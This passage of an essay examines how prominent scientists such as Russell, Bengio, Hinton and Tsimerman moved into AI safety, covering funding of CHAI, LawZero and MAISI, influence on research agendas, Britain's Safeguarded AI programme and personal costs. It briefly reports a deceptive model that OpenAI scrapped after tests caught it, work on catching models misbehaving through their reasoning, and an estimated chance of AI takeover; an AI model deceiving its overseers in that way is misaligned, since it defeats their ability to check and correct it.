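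Mathematicians disagree with one another too. Three months after Tsimerman's move, Sergiu Klainerman, a Princeton mathematician known for his work on Einstein's equations, took up the question in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He correctly points out that programs that improve their own code or discover algorithms don't by themselves demonstrate that general intelligence can accelerate itself. However, people who worry about this possibility don't usually claim that anyone has demonstrated it.

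One objection is that fame in one subject doesn't make someone an expert in another. This applies to Klainerman as much as to Tsimerman, and to Tegmark's early warnings more than to Russell's. Even for AI researchers, predicting what a technology will do to society is a different skill from building it. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. If forecasting skill matters most, the public should perhaps be less worried than Hinton is. But nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, and superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that are settled within a few years.

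The opposite complaint is that eminent AI researchers dismiss a subject they haven't studied. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read them. Seniority seems to make little difference, since Grace and colleagues found that senior and junior researchers gave much the same chance of an extremely bad outcome. Surveys are therefore a better guide to what AI researchers think than a count of the three Turing Award winners, two of whom are alarmed and one of whom is not.

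### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written an influential critique of large language models, responded to the pause letter by saying that it described imaginary dangers and ignored the people AI was already harming. They pointed to the unpaid use of workers' data, the spread of fake content and the growing power of a few companies. O'Donovan and colleagues make a similar case and urge researchers and policymakers to work on the risks that already concern the public.

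Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. In three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, published in 2025, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, described its immediate harms or praised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but didn't reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, people worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

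This is good evidence against the claim that frightening people about extinction makes them forget everything else, at least in the short term. Officials may respond differently because they have to divide limited staff and hearings among risks. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, narrowed its scope in 2026, dropping subjects such as bias and privacy. Other bodies cover those subjects, so the change may have done no harm, but an experiment with headlines cannot detect this kind of shift.

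## The money and institutions built around these scientists

A scientist's reputation attracts money as well as attention. All five scientists have founded or now lead at least one organisation concerned with AI safety.

| Institution | Scientist | Year | Main funders and known sums | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Tegmark, with four others | 2014 | Elon Musk, $10 million pledge (2015); Vitalik Buterin, cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper (2021) | US nonprofit |
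| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | Russell | 2016 | Open Philanthropy, $5.6 million (2016) and $11.4 million (2021) | Centre within a public university |
| AI Safety Foundation | Hinton, co-founder | Hinton Lectures since 2024 | Lecture sponsors Manulife and TELUS | Foundation |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | Russell, president | First conference in 2025 | — | Nonprofit association |
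| LawZero | Bengio | 2025 | Philanthropists, about US$35 million by April 2026; Canada and Germany, up to C$300 million | Nonprofit |
| Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) | Tsimerman, co-founder | 2026 | Coefficient Giving, $10 million | Independent institute |

Russell's association holds conferences and Hinton's foundation runs public lectures, so neither needs as much money as a research institute. The scientists' organizations differ more in their work than in their donors. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has funded CHAI, LawZero and MAISI, and Tegmark's institute has given money to Russell and Bengio.

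### The grant that started CHAI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year, to Berkeley for Russell's centre. The annual amount was about a sixth of what AI Impacts estimates the whole field spent in 2016. Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year.

Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. He had committed most of it or soon would. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but those grants were highly competitive and the decision was many months away. Open Philanthropy made its grant without waiting for that decision. It knew of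 no other funder likely to give a substantial sum soon, and it understood that Russell wouldn't announce a centre without one. So CHAI probably wouldn't have opened in 2016 without the grant.

Most of the reasons Open Philanthropy gave were about building a field. It said a centre would make it easier for curious researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it, and would let people already committed to the subject spend more time on it. It was also studying how new fields get started, and had the impression that successful philanthropists very often fund academic centres. It was much less definite about the research, listing only topics that the centre "may focus on", but it said that supporting Russell's work in general was likely to be beneficial.

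Open Philanthropy also published a forecast, giving a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers. The grant would cover only about half of the $2 million. Open Philanthropy therefore made the grant while thinking it quite possible that the centre would stay small or fail to impress. The forecast did not cover whether CHAI's research would make AI systems safer, which nobody could have judged in two years.

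In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CHAI with about $11.4 million over another five years. This doubled the annual sum to about $2.3 million, still only a third of the budget Russell had hoped for. By then the funder could judge CHAI by its papers and graduates as well as by Russell's reputation, so the renewal is better evidence of the centre's quality than the first grant.

### The Future of Life Institute's windfall

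The Future of Life Institute owes most of its wealth to Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The makers of Shiba Inu, a token that began as a joke, had sent him a huge number of the tokens, and in 2021 he gave some to the institute. Politico reported in 2024 that the gift was worth about $665 million when he made it, more than 60 times Musk's pledge. The institute presumably received less than that when it sold the tokens, because selling so many drives down the price.

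The gift allowed the institute to become a large funder itself. It announced a $25 million grant programme in 2021 and later helped fund LawZero. The gift also freed it from having to ask donors for money every year, which is useful for an organisation that campaigns against what some of the world's richest companies are doing.

But regular fundraising also lets outside funders refuse further support. Open Philanthropy could have declined to renew CHAI's grant if the first five years had gone badly. No funder can withhold money that the institute already owns, so its own board has to notice if it spends that money badly.

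### How much LawZero has raised

Press reports give different figures for LawZero's starting money. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) put it at $30 million, The Decoder at nearly $30 million, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* at $40 million. Be Giant is Canadian and probably meant Canadian dollars, since US$30 million was worth about C$41 million when LawZero launched in June 2025. LawZero had raised US$35 million by April 2026, which fits these reports if later gifts made up the difference. One later gift was a Gates Foundation grant that LawZero (2025) announced in August.

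The Canadian and German commitment is much larger. On 16 September 2026, at a conference in Montreal, the two governments announced what LawZero (2026) called "a commitment of up to $300M" in Canadian dollars, a little over US$200 million. The governments may end up paying less, but some headlines left out "up to" and reported C$300 million as money received.

The announcement came during that month's public alarm about AI, but the alarm didn't cause it. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) had reported in February that Canada's government had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer". LawZero couldn't yet say how much money it wanted.

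Germany is to provide half of the total, about €100 million. The German half will support research and development at a new LawZero site in Germany, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*. LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin. The money will also pay for more researchers and large-scale computing equipment. Part of this equipment will be in Canada, in partnership with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C, Fortin (2026) reported in *Canada et Allemagne misent jusqu’à 300 M$ sur l’IA de Yoshua Bengio*.

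Salaries could use up most of LawZero's funding. It started with about 15 researchers and, according to Hemmadi, wants more than 200 staff. At C$250,000 each a year, 200 people would cost C$250 million over five years, leaving C$50 million for computing. That might be enough for the guardrail LawZero wants to build first, but not for a full-scale Scientist AI, which would cost billions. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027.

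This is still a huge sum by the standards of AI safety. The field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, and if each cost US$200,000, the total would have been US$220 million, about the same as the whole commitment. Germany's contribution to LawZero alone is twice the size of one of the larger private pledges in the field. A German technology investor made that pledge on the day of the announcement, and *Deutscher Tech-Investor Jan Beckers stellt 50 Millionen Euro bereit* (2026) puts it at €50 million over three to seven years.

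The Canadian and German commitment is small by the standards of a frontier lab. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024. At that rate, the entire commitment would have lasted about 11 days, and OpenAI now spends much more. LawZero can't match the labs by buying what they buy.

### Who could put pressure on LawZero

LawZero is a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders who could demand a profit. Bengio told Goldman that LawZero would face difficult decisions about whom to work with and how to share its results without creating "a tool of domination". Its board is supposed to keep those decisions in line with democratic values and human rights.

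In January LawZero (2026) named Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, as chair of its board. The other members include Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. LawZero also has an advisory council, whose members are unpaid, according to LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand*. Council members can object more freely because they don't depend on LawZero for a living, but they can only advise and have no power to block decisions.

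Eitel, Cuéllar and Harari are well placed to judge whether a government's conditions are acceptable. None of them is an AI researcher, so they will have to rely on Bengio or outside experts to tell them whether Scientist AI is working.

They may also find it hard to refuse a government. If Canada and Germany pay in full, they will have supplied about 85% of the money LawZero is known to have raised. Neither government could close LawZero alone, but losing either would cost it more than 40% of its funding.

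The Canadian and German governments want more from LawZero than safety. In February, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible joint project under an alliance meant to reduce the two countries' dependence on foreign technology. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) quotes Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, as saying it would help ensure the next generation of AI was built "on Canadian terms".

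For now these interests align with Bengio's, since he needs researchers and computers somewhere. They could conflict if he develops a guardrail that works. It might then be safest to give it immediately to American and Chinese labs, whose agents are the most capable, but a minister who funded it as national technology might want Canadian and German companies to have it first.

Private donors have interests too. Several of the people behind LawZero's early funding had also invested in Anthropic, a frontier lab. At its launch, LawZero listed donors including Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Tallinn had led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Schmidt also invested in it, as did Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. These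 ties don't seem to have softened Bengio's criticism of frontier labs, since in October 2026 he was urging safety researchers to leave them, including Anthropic.

The sponsors of the Hinton Lectures gained a more visible benefit, places on the panels. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* lists four people who joined Paul Christiano on the panels of the first two nights, including one each from the insurer Manulife, the telephone company TELUS and the Global Risk Institute, a founding partner of the series. The Manulife and TELUS executives were his only fellow panellists on the night about keeping control of self-improving AI, a subject on which neither company has any obvious expertise. Christiano still gave his estimate of about a 50% chance of an AI takeover, so sponsorship evidently didn't tone down the lectures. The committee that helps choose the lecturer includes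 Hinton and Roger Grosse, but also Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

### Funding a person before there is a plan

In each of these cases, the funder chose the scientists before anyone could evaluate the results. When Open Philanthropy chose Russell in 2016, it had a list of possible topics and a high opinion of him. Canada signed its letter of intent with LawZero more than four months before Bengio and his colleagues published their safety case. Coefficient Giving's grant will bring mathematicians together partly to work out which problems to study.

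Funding scientists based on their past work can be sensible in a young field. Nobody has a proven plan for controlling very capable AI, so a funder who insists on one will fund nothing. A scientist's record at least shows that they can choose good problems and finish work on them.

A scientist's reputation can also help in some of the ways the money is meant to. It can make a university more willing to house an unusual centre, and professors and students more willing to join, as Russell's did at Berkeley. The evidence is clearest for access to governments. Bengio had testified to the US Senate and chaired a scientific report for dozens of governments before he asked two of them for money. Canada and Germany would probably not have promised C$300 million to an unknown team with the same proposal and no working system. This shows that a famous name can raise public money, but it is not evidence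 that Scientist AI is the best use of it.

These institutions risk depending too heavily on their founders. CHAI is fairly well protected because Berkeley received the grant and several professors supervise students there. At LawZero, Bengio shares the presidency with Sam Ramadori, who used to run a company that makes AI for managing buildings. Ramadori could keep the organisation running if Bengio left, but its research is based on Bengio's ideas, which also attracted the donors. MAISI's founder, Tsimerman, may have too little time for it because of his job at OpenAI.

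Whether famous scientists take money from less famous groups depends on the funder. Germany probably wouldn't have divided €100 million among small alignment groups if LawZero hadn't existed, so most of that money is probably new to the field. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, chooses among people who already want to work on AI safety. The $10 million it gave MAISI could have paid 50 researchers $200,000 each for a year. MAISI is worth more than those researchers' work only if some of its visiting professors stay in the field or solve something the researchers would not have.

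The case for a philanthropist to fund an eminent scientist is strongest at the beginning, when no one else will. LawZero, which has two governments behind it, no longer needs private donors as much as Russell's centre needed Open Philanthropy in 2016. Private donations can still make LawZero less dependent on those governments and so better able to resist them. But a donor who wants the most research for the money should probably look for a good group whose leader isn't famous enough to attract government funding.

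## How far the newcomers changed what safety researchers work on

A scientist can become famous in a field without changing what anyone else in it works on. Citations are weak evidence of such a change, because researchers often cite a well-known paper to introduce a problem, or to disagree with it, and then carry on with work they would have done anyway. Better evidence comes from who wrote follow-up papers, what a scientist's former students do now, which methods the frontier labs use, and what governments have paid for.

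### The newcomers' share of research

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts a year of papers and blog posts into research agendas and estimates how many people work on most of them. The largest agenda, which it calls iterative alignment, involves adjusting a model until it behaves better, and companies do most of this work. Two of the busiest agendas, reverse engineering and sparse coding, are part of interpretability. Researchers in reverse engineering try to work out the steps a network takes to reach its answers, while those in sparse coding try to break its internal activity into features people can recognise.

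| Agenda | Senior entrants who contributed | Estimated full-time workers | Papers and posts listed for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | — | More than 500 | 18 |
| Reverse engineering | Tegmark, Russell | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding | Tegmark | 50–100 | 44 |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Tegmark, Russell, Bengio | 10–100 | 5 |
| Assistance games | Russell | No estimate | 5 |
| Scientist AI | Bengio | 1–10 | 2 |

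The three agendas that senior entrants started or helped to start account for 12 items, compared with 77 for the two kinds of interpretability. Few of the 12 come from independent researchers. One of the two papers under Scientist AI is Bengio's own proposal. The other is about programs that automate scientific research, which have little in common with his design except the name. Arb Research found criticism of Scientist AI "hard to find", probably because few people had engaged with the proposal, which was less than a year old at the time.

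At least four of the five papers on assistance games came wholly or partly from Berkeley. Two of those four drop the central step in Russell's theory, which is working out what the person wants. Their assistants instead try to give the person more control over what happens next.

Tegmark's influence is easier to see in interpretability, where he joined a large body of work that others had begun. He co-wrote at least two of the 33 items on reverse engineering. One found that language models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. Other researchers can check that result on the same models and soon build on it.

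These figures are rough. The Shallow Review team divided about 70 agendas among themselves and spent only about two hours on each. A reader of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* pointed out invented titles in an unrelated entry. The estimate of 1 to 10 people for Scientist AI looks too low because LawZero launched that June with about 15 researchers. The estimate for iterative alignment alone is close to the 600 technical workers that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted in the whole field, so the two must define a safety researcher differently. The review also mostly captures work that is ready to publish, which disadvantages new proposals. But these errors are too small to explain a gap of 77 to 12.

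The number of people working on Scientist AI could soon rise sharply. If LawZero hires the 200 staff it wants, it will match Arb Research's highest estimate of the number of people working on reverse engineering. Because two governments' money would help fund that hiring, papers from people LawZero doesn't pay would be better evidence that the idea had persuaded other researchers.

### Where CHAI's people went

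Russell has had longer than Bengio to train researchers. CHAI (2021) announced the next positions of five people who were leaving, and Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, listed four more who had just finished doctorates:

| Destination | People |
|---|---|
| Professorships at MIT, Oregon State and Carnegie Mellon | 3 |
| Other university places (a postdoctoral post and a master's degree) | 2 |
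| Companies (DeepMind, Google Research and the self-driving car company Cruise) | 3 |
| An AI safety organisation | 1 |

The last of these was Adam Gleave, whom CHAI's *Our People* lists as the founder of FAR.AI, the nonprofit that runs the Alignment Workshops. Nine people are a small sample, and someone's type of employer doesn't show whether they work on safety.

CHAI's influence is clearest at Google DeepMind. Rohin Shah is the first author listed on the company's published safety plan. He had begun a doctorate at Berkeley in another part of computer science before he moved to CHAI and started the Alignment Newsletter. Arb Research also names Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's original investigators, and Erik Jenner, another former student. Open Philanthropy had hoped its grant would have this effect.

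Most of these people no longer work mainly on assistance games. Scott Emmons studied them as a student of Russell's, then went to DeepMind, where he led a paper on whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the first papers on assistance games, became a professor at MIT. His student Stephen Casper works on preventing people from removing the safeguards from models that anyone can download.

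CHAI itself had broader interests by then. Its students published 32 papers in the year to April 2023, and assistance games were one of the centre's five main themes. Its best-known result that year was an attack on existing Go programs that normally defeat any human. CHAI researchers, including Gleave and Russell, beat them with a simple strategy that Russell said no human would fall for. He took this as evidence that systems built with deep learning don't really understand what they are doing.

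Some former CHAI members have carried Russell's concerns into Bengio's project. Michael Cohen, a postdoctoral researcher under Russell, co-wrote the 2024 paper on cautious guardrails and the 2025 Scientist AI proposal. Others disagree with Russell, their former supervisor. Arb Research lists Gleave among the critics of guaranteed safe AI, which Russell helped propose. CHAI has therefore increased the number of people who work on safety more than it has determined what they work on.

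### What the labs' methods owe to Russell

RLHF, the usual way of training chatbots, came from a different line of research. Computer scientists were already training programs on people's ratings and comparisons when CHAI opened. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made this work with deep learning. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip looked more like a backflip. One network learned to predict the answers, and a second learned to move the robot in ways that the first scored highly. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach the robot a backflip. OpenAI later used the method on language models, which led to ChatGPT.

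Christiano and colleagues cited Russell on the danger that a machine's objective won't match what people want. They also cited his work on inverse reinforcement learning, but set the method aside because it needs a person to demonstrate the task, and people can't show an oddly shaped robot how to move.

The two methods do share some mathematics. Both usually rely on the simplification that people err less often when more is at stake. If the scoring network gives answer A a score of *a* and answer B a score of *b*, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

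1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*))

A lead of 2 points therefore means about 88% of people should prefer A. Statisticians were using this formula for paired comparisons in the 1950s, so its use in both methods doesn't show that one came from the other.

After learning from people, a machine in an assistance game still accounts for its uncertainty about what they want whenever it acts, whereas in RLHF engineers settle on a scoring network and train the model to score highly on it. RLHF therefore still follows Russell's "standard model", but with an objective learned from people instead of one written by a designer.

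*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a CHAI postdoctoral researcher, groups RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning with constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles. The grouping makes sense because all three aim to teach a machine what people want. The labs adopted RLHF and constitutional AI, which work on language models without a formal account of the machine's uncertainty. Russell probably influenced how the labs' researchers describe the problem more than how they try to solve it. This fits Christiano's remark that Russell's team had greatly clarified the field's aims.

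Provable safety has had even less effect on the labs. Arb Research names more than 30 papers and posts from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025, and none is about assistance games or formal proofs of safety. Labs do train models to write computer-checked proofs, but mainly to make them better at mathematics and programming.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run since mid-2024, is the best test so far of what a government can do with these ideas, although Canada and Germany have promised LawZero more money. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. David Dalrymple, who designed the programme, wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another system act only if it could show that the action was safe enough. He planned to demonstrate gatekeepers in areas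 such as electricity grids and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through them.

Bengio became the programme's scientific director in August 2024. ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024) said he would advise on the whole programme, especially the machine learning and the applications. It also said his research, then called Cautious Scientist AI, aligned closely with the gatekeeper. The machine-learning work was to centre on one grant of £18 million, nearly a third of the budget. ARIA wanted the money to go to an organisation whose governance was strong enough to keep it working for the benefit of humanity, with support from Dalrymple and Bengio.

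ARIA never awarded the grant. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said he would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought ordinary models would soon have many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping the grant immediately.

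ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA (2026) reported in April that Dalrymple had handed the programme over to Nora Ammann after almost three years. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from that May, Ammann wrote that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient, starting with computer security.

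The tools are meant to help many AI agents work on the same proof, with a small, trusted program checking the results. Some of the proofs would use certificates, which are hard to find but easier to check. For a power grid, a certificate could be a formula that assigns a number to each state of the grid, with zero meaning normal operation. If the checker confirms that the grid's controller always brings this number towards zero, the grid must return to normal after any disturbance the model covers.

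ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. This use of proofs is older than guaranteed safe AI. About a decade ago, a US military research programme put formally verified software on a helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attacks by testers. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, is now ARIA's chief executive.

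Safeguarded AI is good evidence that proposals for provable safety can win public money, but weaker evidence of Bengio's influence. Dalrymple, a software engineer, published the plan months before Bengio joined, and ARIA's programme page no longer lists Bengio on the team. ARIA has also kept the proof tools, the part furthest from Bengio's research, and given up the campaign for gatekeepers. The programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves about a year to show that the tools work on software people use.

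### Why the newcomers want new designs

Russell, Bengio and Tegmark all want AI systems that are safe by design, while most of the field studies and adjusts the models that companies already have. Their training explains only part of this preference. Russell spent decades on systems built from logic and probability, and his proposal uses both. But Bengio wants a new design even though he helped to create deep learning, and Christiano trained in theoretical computer science but developed RLHF, a method for adjusting existing models. Newcomers also weren't the first to take the design approach, since MIRI was trying to work out the theory of a safe machine from first principles before any of them arrived.

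Distance from the labs seems to matter more. It makes new designs more attractive, and people's research often changes when they move. At DeepMind, Emmons turned to monitoring existing models. Aaronson designed a watermark for ChatGPT at OpenAI, and after returning to Texas he co-wrote a theoretical paper on a conjecture about neural networks. The conjecture is roughly that if a network has a property too unlikely to be a coincidence, there should be an explanation short enough to check. Lab employees, unlike professors, also have products to fix. But people who like working on existing models are more likely to join a lab, and outsiders can study models too, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with Llama-2.

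The newcomers may also be right that current methods won't be enough. According to Arb Research, iterative alignment relies on a long list of assumptions, including that a model would find it hard to deceive people on its first attempt. Some people inside the labs share these doubts. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, wrote "Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem", one of the criticisms that Arb Research lists. The deceptive model that OpenAI scrapped in the autumn of 2026 is further evidence, though OpenAI's tests caught it before release.

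Even so, a new design won't necessarily work, or be ready in time, just because current methods are weak. Critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly share its proponents' worry about advanced AI but doubt their solution. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what fraction of economically valuable work AI could do if people used it only for tasks they could formally verify. Timing is the harder problem. Dalrymple believed in his design and had a government budget, but frontier AI still overtook his plan in less than two years.

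So far the newcomers have turned to existing models more than the field has turned to new designs. LawZero's plans include a guardrail adapted from an existing language model, and Russell's colleagues have sketched an assistance game for chatbots. Ammann's programme needs frontier models to write its proofs. She lists as an open question whether those models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". That depends largely on the methods that Russell and Bengio consider inadequate.

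## What these scientists gave up

None of the five scientists risked poverty by taking up AI safety. Russell, Tegmark and Bengio remained professors, Tsimerman took leave from his post, and Hinton left Google at 75. Some gave up much more research than others. At least three have described feeling distressed. Some of that distress came from believing AI was dangerous, so they would probably have felt it even if they had not changed their work.

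| Scientist | Post | Research set aside | Distress he has described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Stayed at Berkeley, now emeritus | Little | — |
| Tegmark | Stayed at MIT | Most of his cosmology | — |
| Bengio | Stopped directing Mila, stayed a professor | The effort to give AI human-level reasoning | Painful doubts about the value of his work |
| Hinton | Left Google | Technical work, which he was finding harder | Months without proper sleep |
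| Tsimerman | On leave from Toronto | Much of his number theory and geometry | Grief at leaving |

### Jobs and income

Hinton didn't have much need for his salary. Fortune noted that Google had bought a company he started for $44 million and that he had then worked there for ten years. In *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), an interview from the day the news of his resignation broke, he called his reasons "complicated". He was finding technical work harder because he had to remember so many fine details. He wanted to praise Google's past caution and thought people would believe him more readily if he no longer worked there. He had also noticed that he censored himself, even if nobody at Google told him what to say. So the job he gave up was already becoming less attractive. According to Lazarus, he had once left a post in the United States over government funding of AI, which was probably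 a greater sacrifice because he still had most of his career ahead of him.

Tsimerman has probably gained money by joining OpenAI, since AI companies usually pay far more than universities, but he may have less freedom there. He had turned down a similar exchange before. As a graduate student, he spent two months as an intern at Jane Street, a trading firm, and he told Quanta Magazine that he preferred mathematics because its longer projects were "freer". He can go back to Toronto if he misses that freedom. Aaronson went back to Texas after two years.

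A permanent post also makes it easier to take a risk on a new subject. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a nationally representative sample of academic researchers how hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms would affect their research. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. The grants weren't real, but the pattern makes sense, because a researcher without tenure whose risky project fails may have no job when the grant runs out.

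### Research left behind

Russell gave up the least, because his safety research grew out of a method he had developed in the 1990s. Tegmark moved much further, from mapping the early universe to studying the inner workings of neural networks, but he made the change over several years.

Bengio gave up the goal of giving neural networks deliberate reasoning, though much of his technical knowledge carried over to Scientist AI. He had pursued that goal for almost a decade, starting with his work on attention, a technique that led to today's language models. In his August 2023 post on the psychology of AI researchers, he described most of his career as a "pure pursuit of knowledge, beautiful, but mostly detached from society", a view he could no longer hold. He also wrote that it had never crossed his mind that some knowledge might be dangerous, or that some code should not be available to everyone.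 He had always published freely, and it was uncomfortable to start doubting that practice.

Tsimerman gave up the most. He posted 11 papers in 2024 and 2025, in several areas of mathematics, not all of which he wanted to write. He spent about two years trying to win the Fields Medal, and dropped the "cool little things here and there" that he used to work on for fun. "I worked hard and sacrificed enjoyment to try and win it," he told Quanta Magazine. After winning, he could have gone back to the fun projects, but he turned to AI safety instead. The podcast TOE described him as grieving as he left.

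But he would have lost some of what he was grieving for anyway. 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese report on the move, summarises a post he wrote before the announcement, in which he explained that his main research centres on the Zilber–Pink conjecture, a broader relative of the André–Oort conjecture. A community of professors, postdoctoral researchers and students works on special cases of it and looks for analogies and strategies. If anybody proved it in general, they would all have to find new problems, which he called disorienting and exhausting. In the past, only another mathematician could have put them in that position, and rarely, but now an AI system might do it at any time.

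If Tsimerman is right that AI will overtake mathematicians by 2028, he gave up about two years of the mathematics he loves by moving to AI safety. If he is wrong, he may have given up much more, depending on how long he stays away. Staying has been hard for some mathematicians too. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) reports both excitement and grief among them, and its author feels both. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a mathematician describes having to confine talk of AI to a separate part of an online research group because it would have overwhelmed everything else.

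### Regret and lost sleep

On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He later wrote that he had never said this to anyone. He did express distress in interviews. He told the BBC that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people who had built their careers and identities around doing something useful for humanity. That August he told TIME that it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb.

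In his post, Bengio uses this experience to explain why AI researchers disagree so strongly about the risks. Most people want to believe that they are good and that their work is worthwhile. Accepting that AI might be catastrophic means questioning both, so it is tempting to look for a reassuring argument instead. He admitted that on some days he wished he could brush the thoughts away and be as he was before 2023.

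He accepted that his own judgement was probably biased too, and warned people on both sides, including himself, against committing too firmly to one view. He compared them to statistical models that fit the same data equally well but make very different predictions where the data are uncertain. His remedy was to give some weight to every view that fits the facts, as Scientist AI is supposed to do with its theories. This is good advice, but it is harder to follow for a scientist who has publicly said he was wrong and raised money on the strength of it, because he would face losses again if he returned to his old view.

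Press accounts of Hinton's regret grew stronger with repetition. The New York Times, in an article that The San Juan Daily Star reprinted, paraphrased him as saying that "a part of him" now regretted his life's work. Fortune (2023) dropped the qualification and wrote that he regretted the work he had devoted his life to. Yet on the same day he told Lazarus, "I don't really have regrets". He explained that when he chose the work, the benefits looked great and certain, while the risks looked distant and uncertain. The choice might have turned out to be unfortunate, he said, but "it was a wise decision at the time". Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker, who interviewed him at length that year, also said on a WNYC Studios programme that Hinton didn't regret what he had done.

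These statements are consistent if regret means thinking you chose badly. Hinton thinks he chose reasonably and may have had bad luck. In November 2026 he suggested that humanity might have been better off without AI, according to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing it*. That is a darker view of the technology than he held in 2023, but it is still a judgement about the outcome.

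He told Lazarus he had been unable to sleep for months, which is a clearer sign that he suffered personally. He had only just left Google, so his new beliefs are a more likely cause than leaving his job. Speaking out may even have helped him.

Hinton and Bengio seem to have kept their friendships despite their public disagreements. In 2025 Hinton still called Yann LeCun a friend, although they disagree about whether AI threatens human survival. Bengio called social media "terribly polarizing", but described the researchers he argued with as generally rational people who shared his values. Tsimerman has had the roughest reception from his own profession, including the insult that Coda Story printed, and it is too early to know whether his standing will recover.

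### What a change of direction usually costs

The best general evidence comes from *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, which Ryan Hill, Dashun Wang and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They examined millions of papers and patents. They scored each paper by comparing the journals it cited with those its author's earlier papers had cited, from 0 for the same mix to 1 for no overlap. Papers closest to the author's past work were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those furthest from it.

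Hill and colleagues also found the penalty among researchers whom outside events had pushed or pulled in a new direction, such as those who turned to COVID-19 in 2020. They checked this group because scientists may change subject when they have run out of good ideas, in which case the change itself would not cause the penalty. The penalty has grown over the past five decades and affects researchers at every stage of their careers.

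In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version, an anonymous referee praised the data but thought that the researchers had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, and that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain part of the result. The penalty also mainly describes the first papers after a move, because once a scientist has published a few papers in the new field, the next one no longer counts as a large pivot. This limits its relevance to AI safety, which needs people who stay longer.

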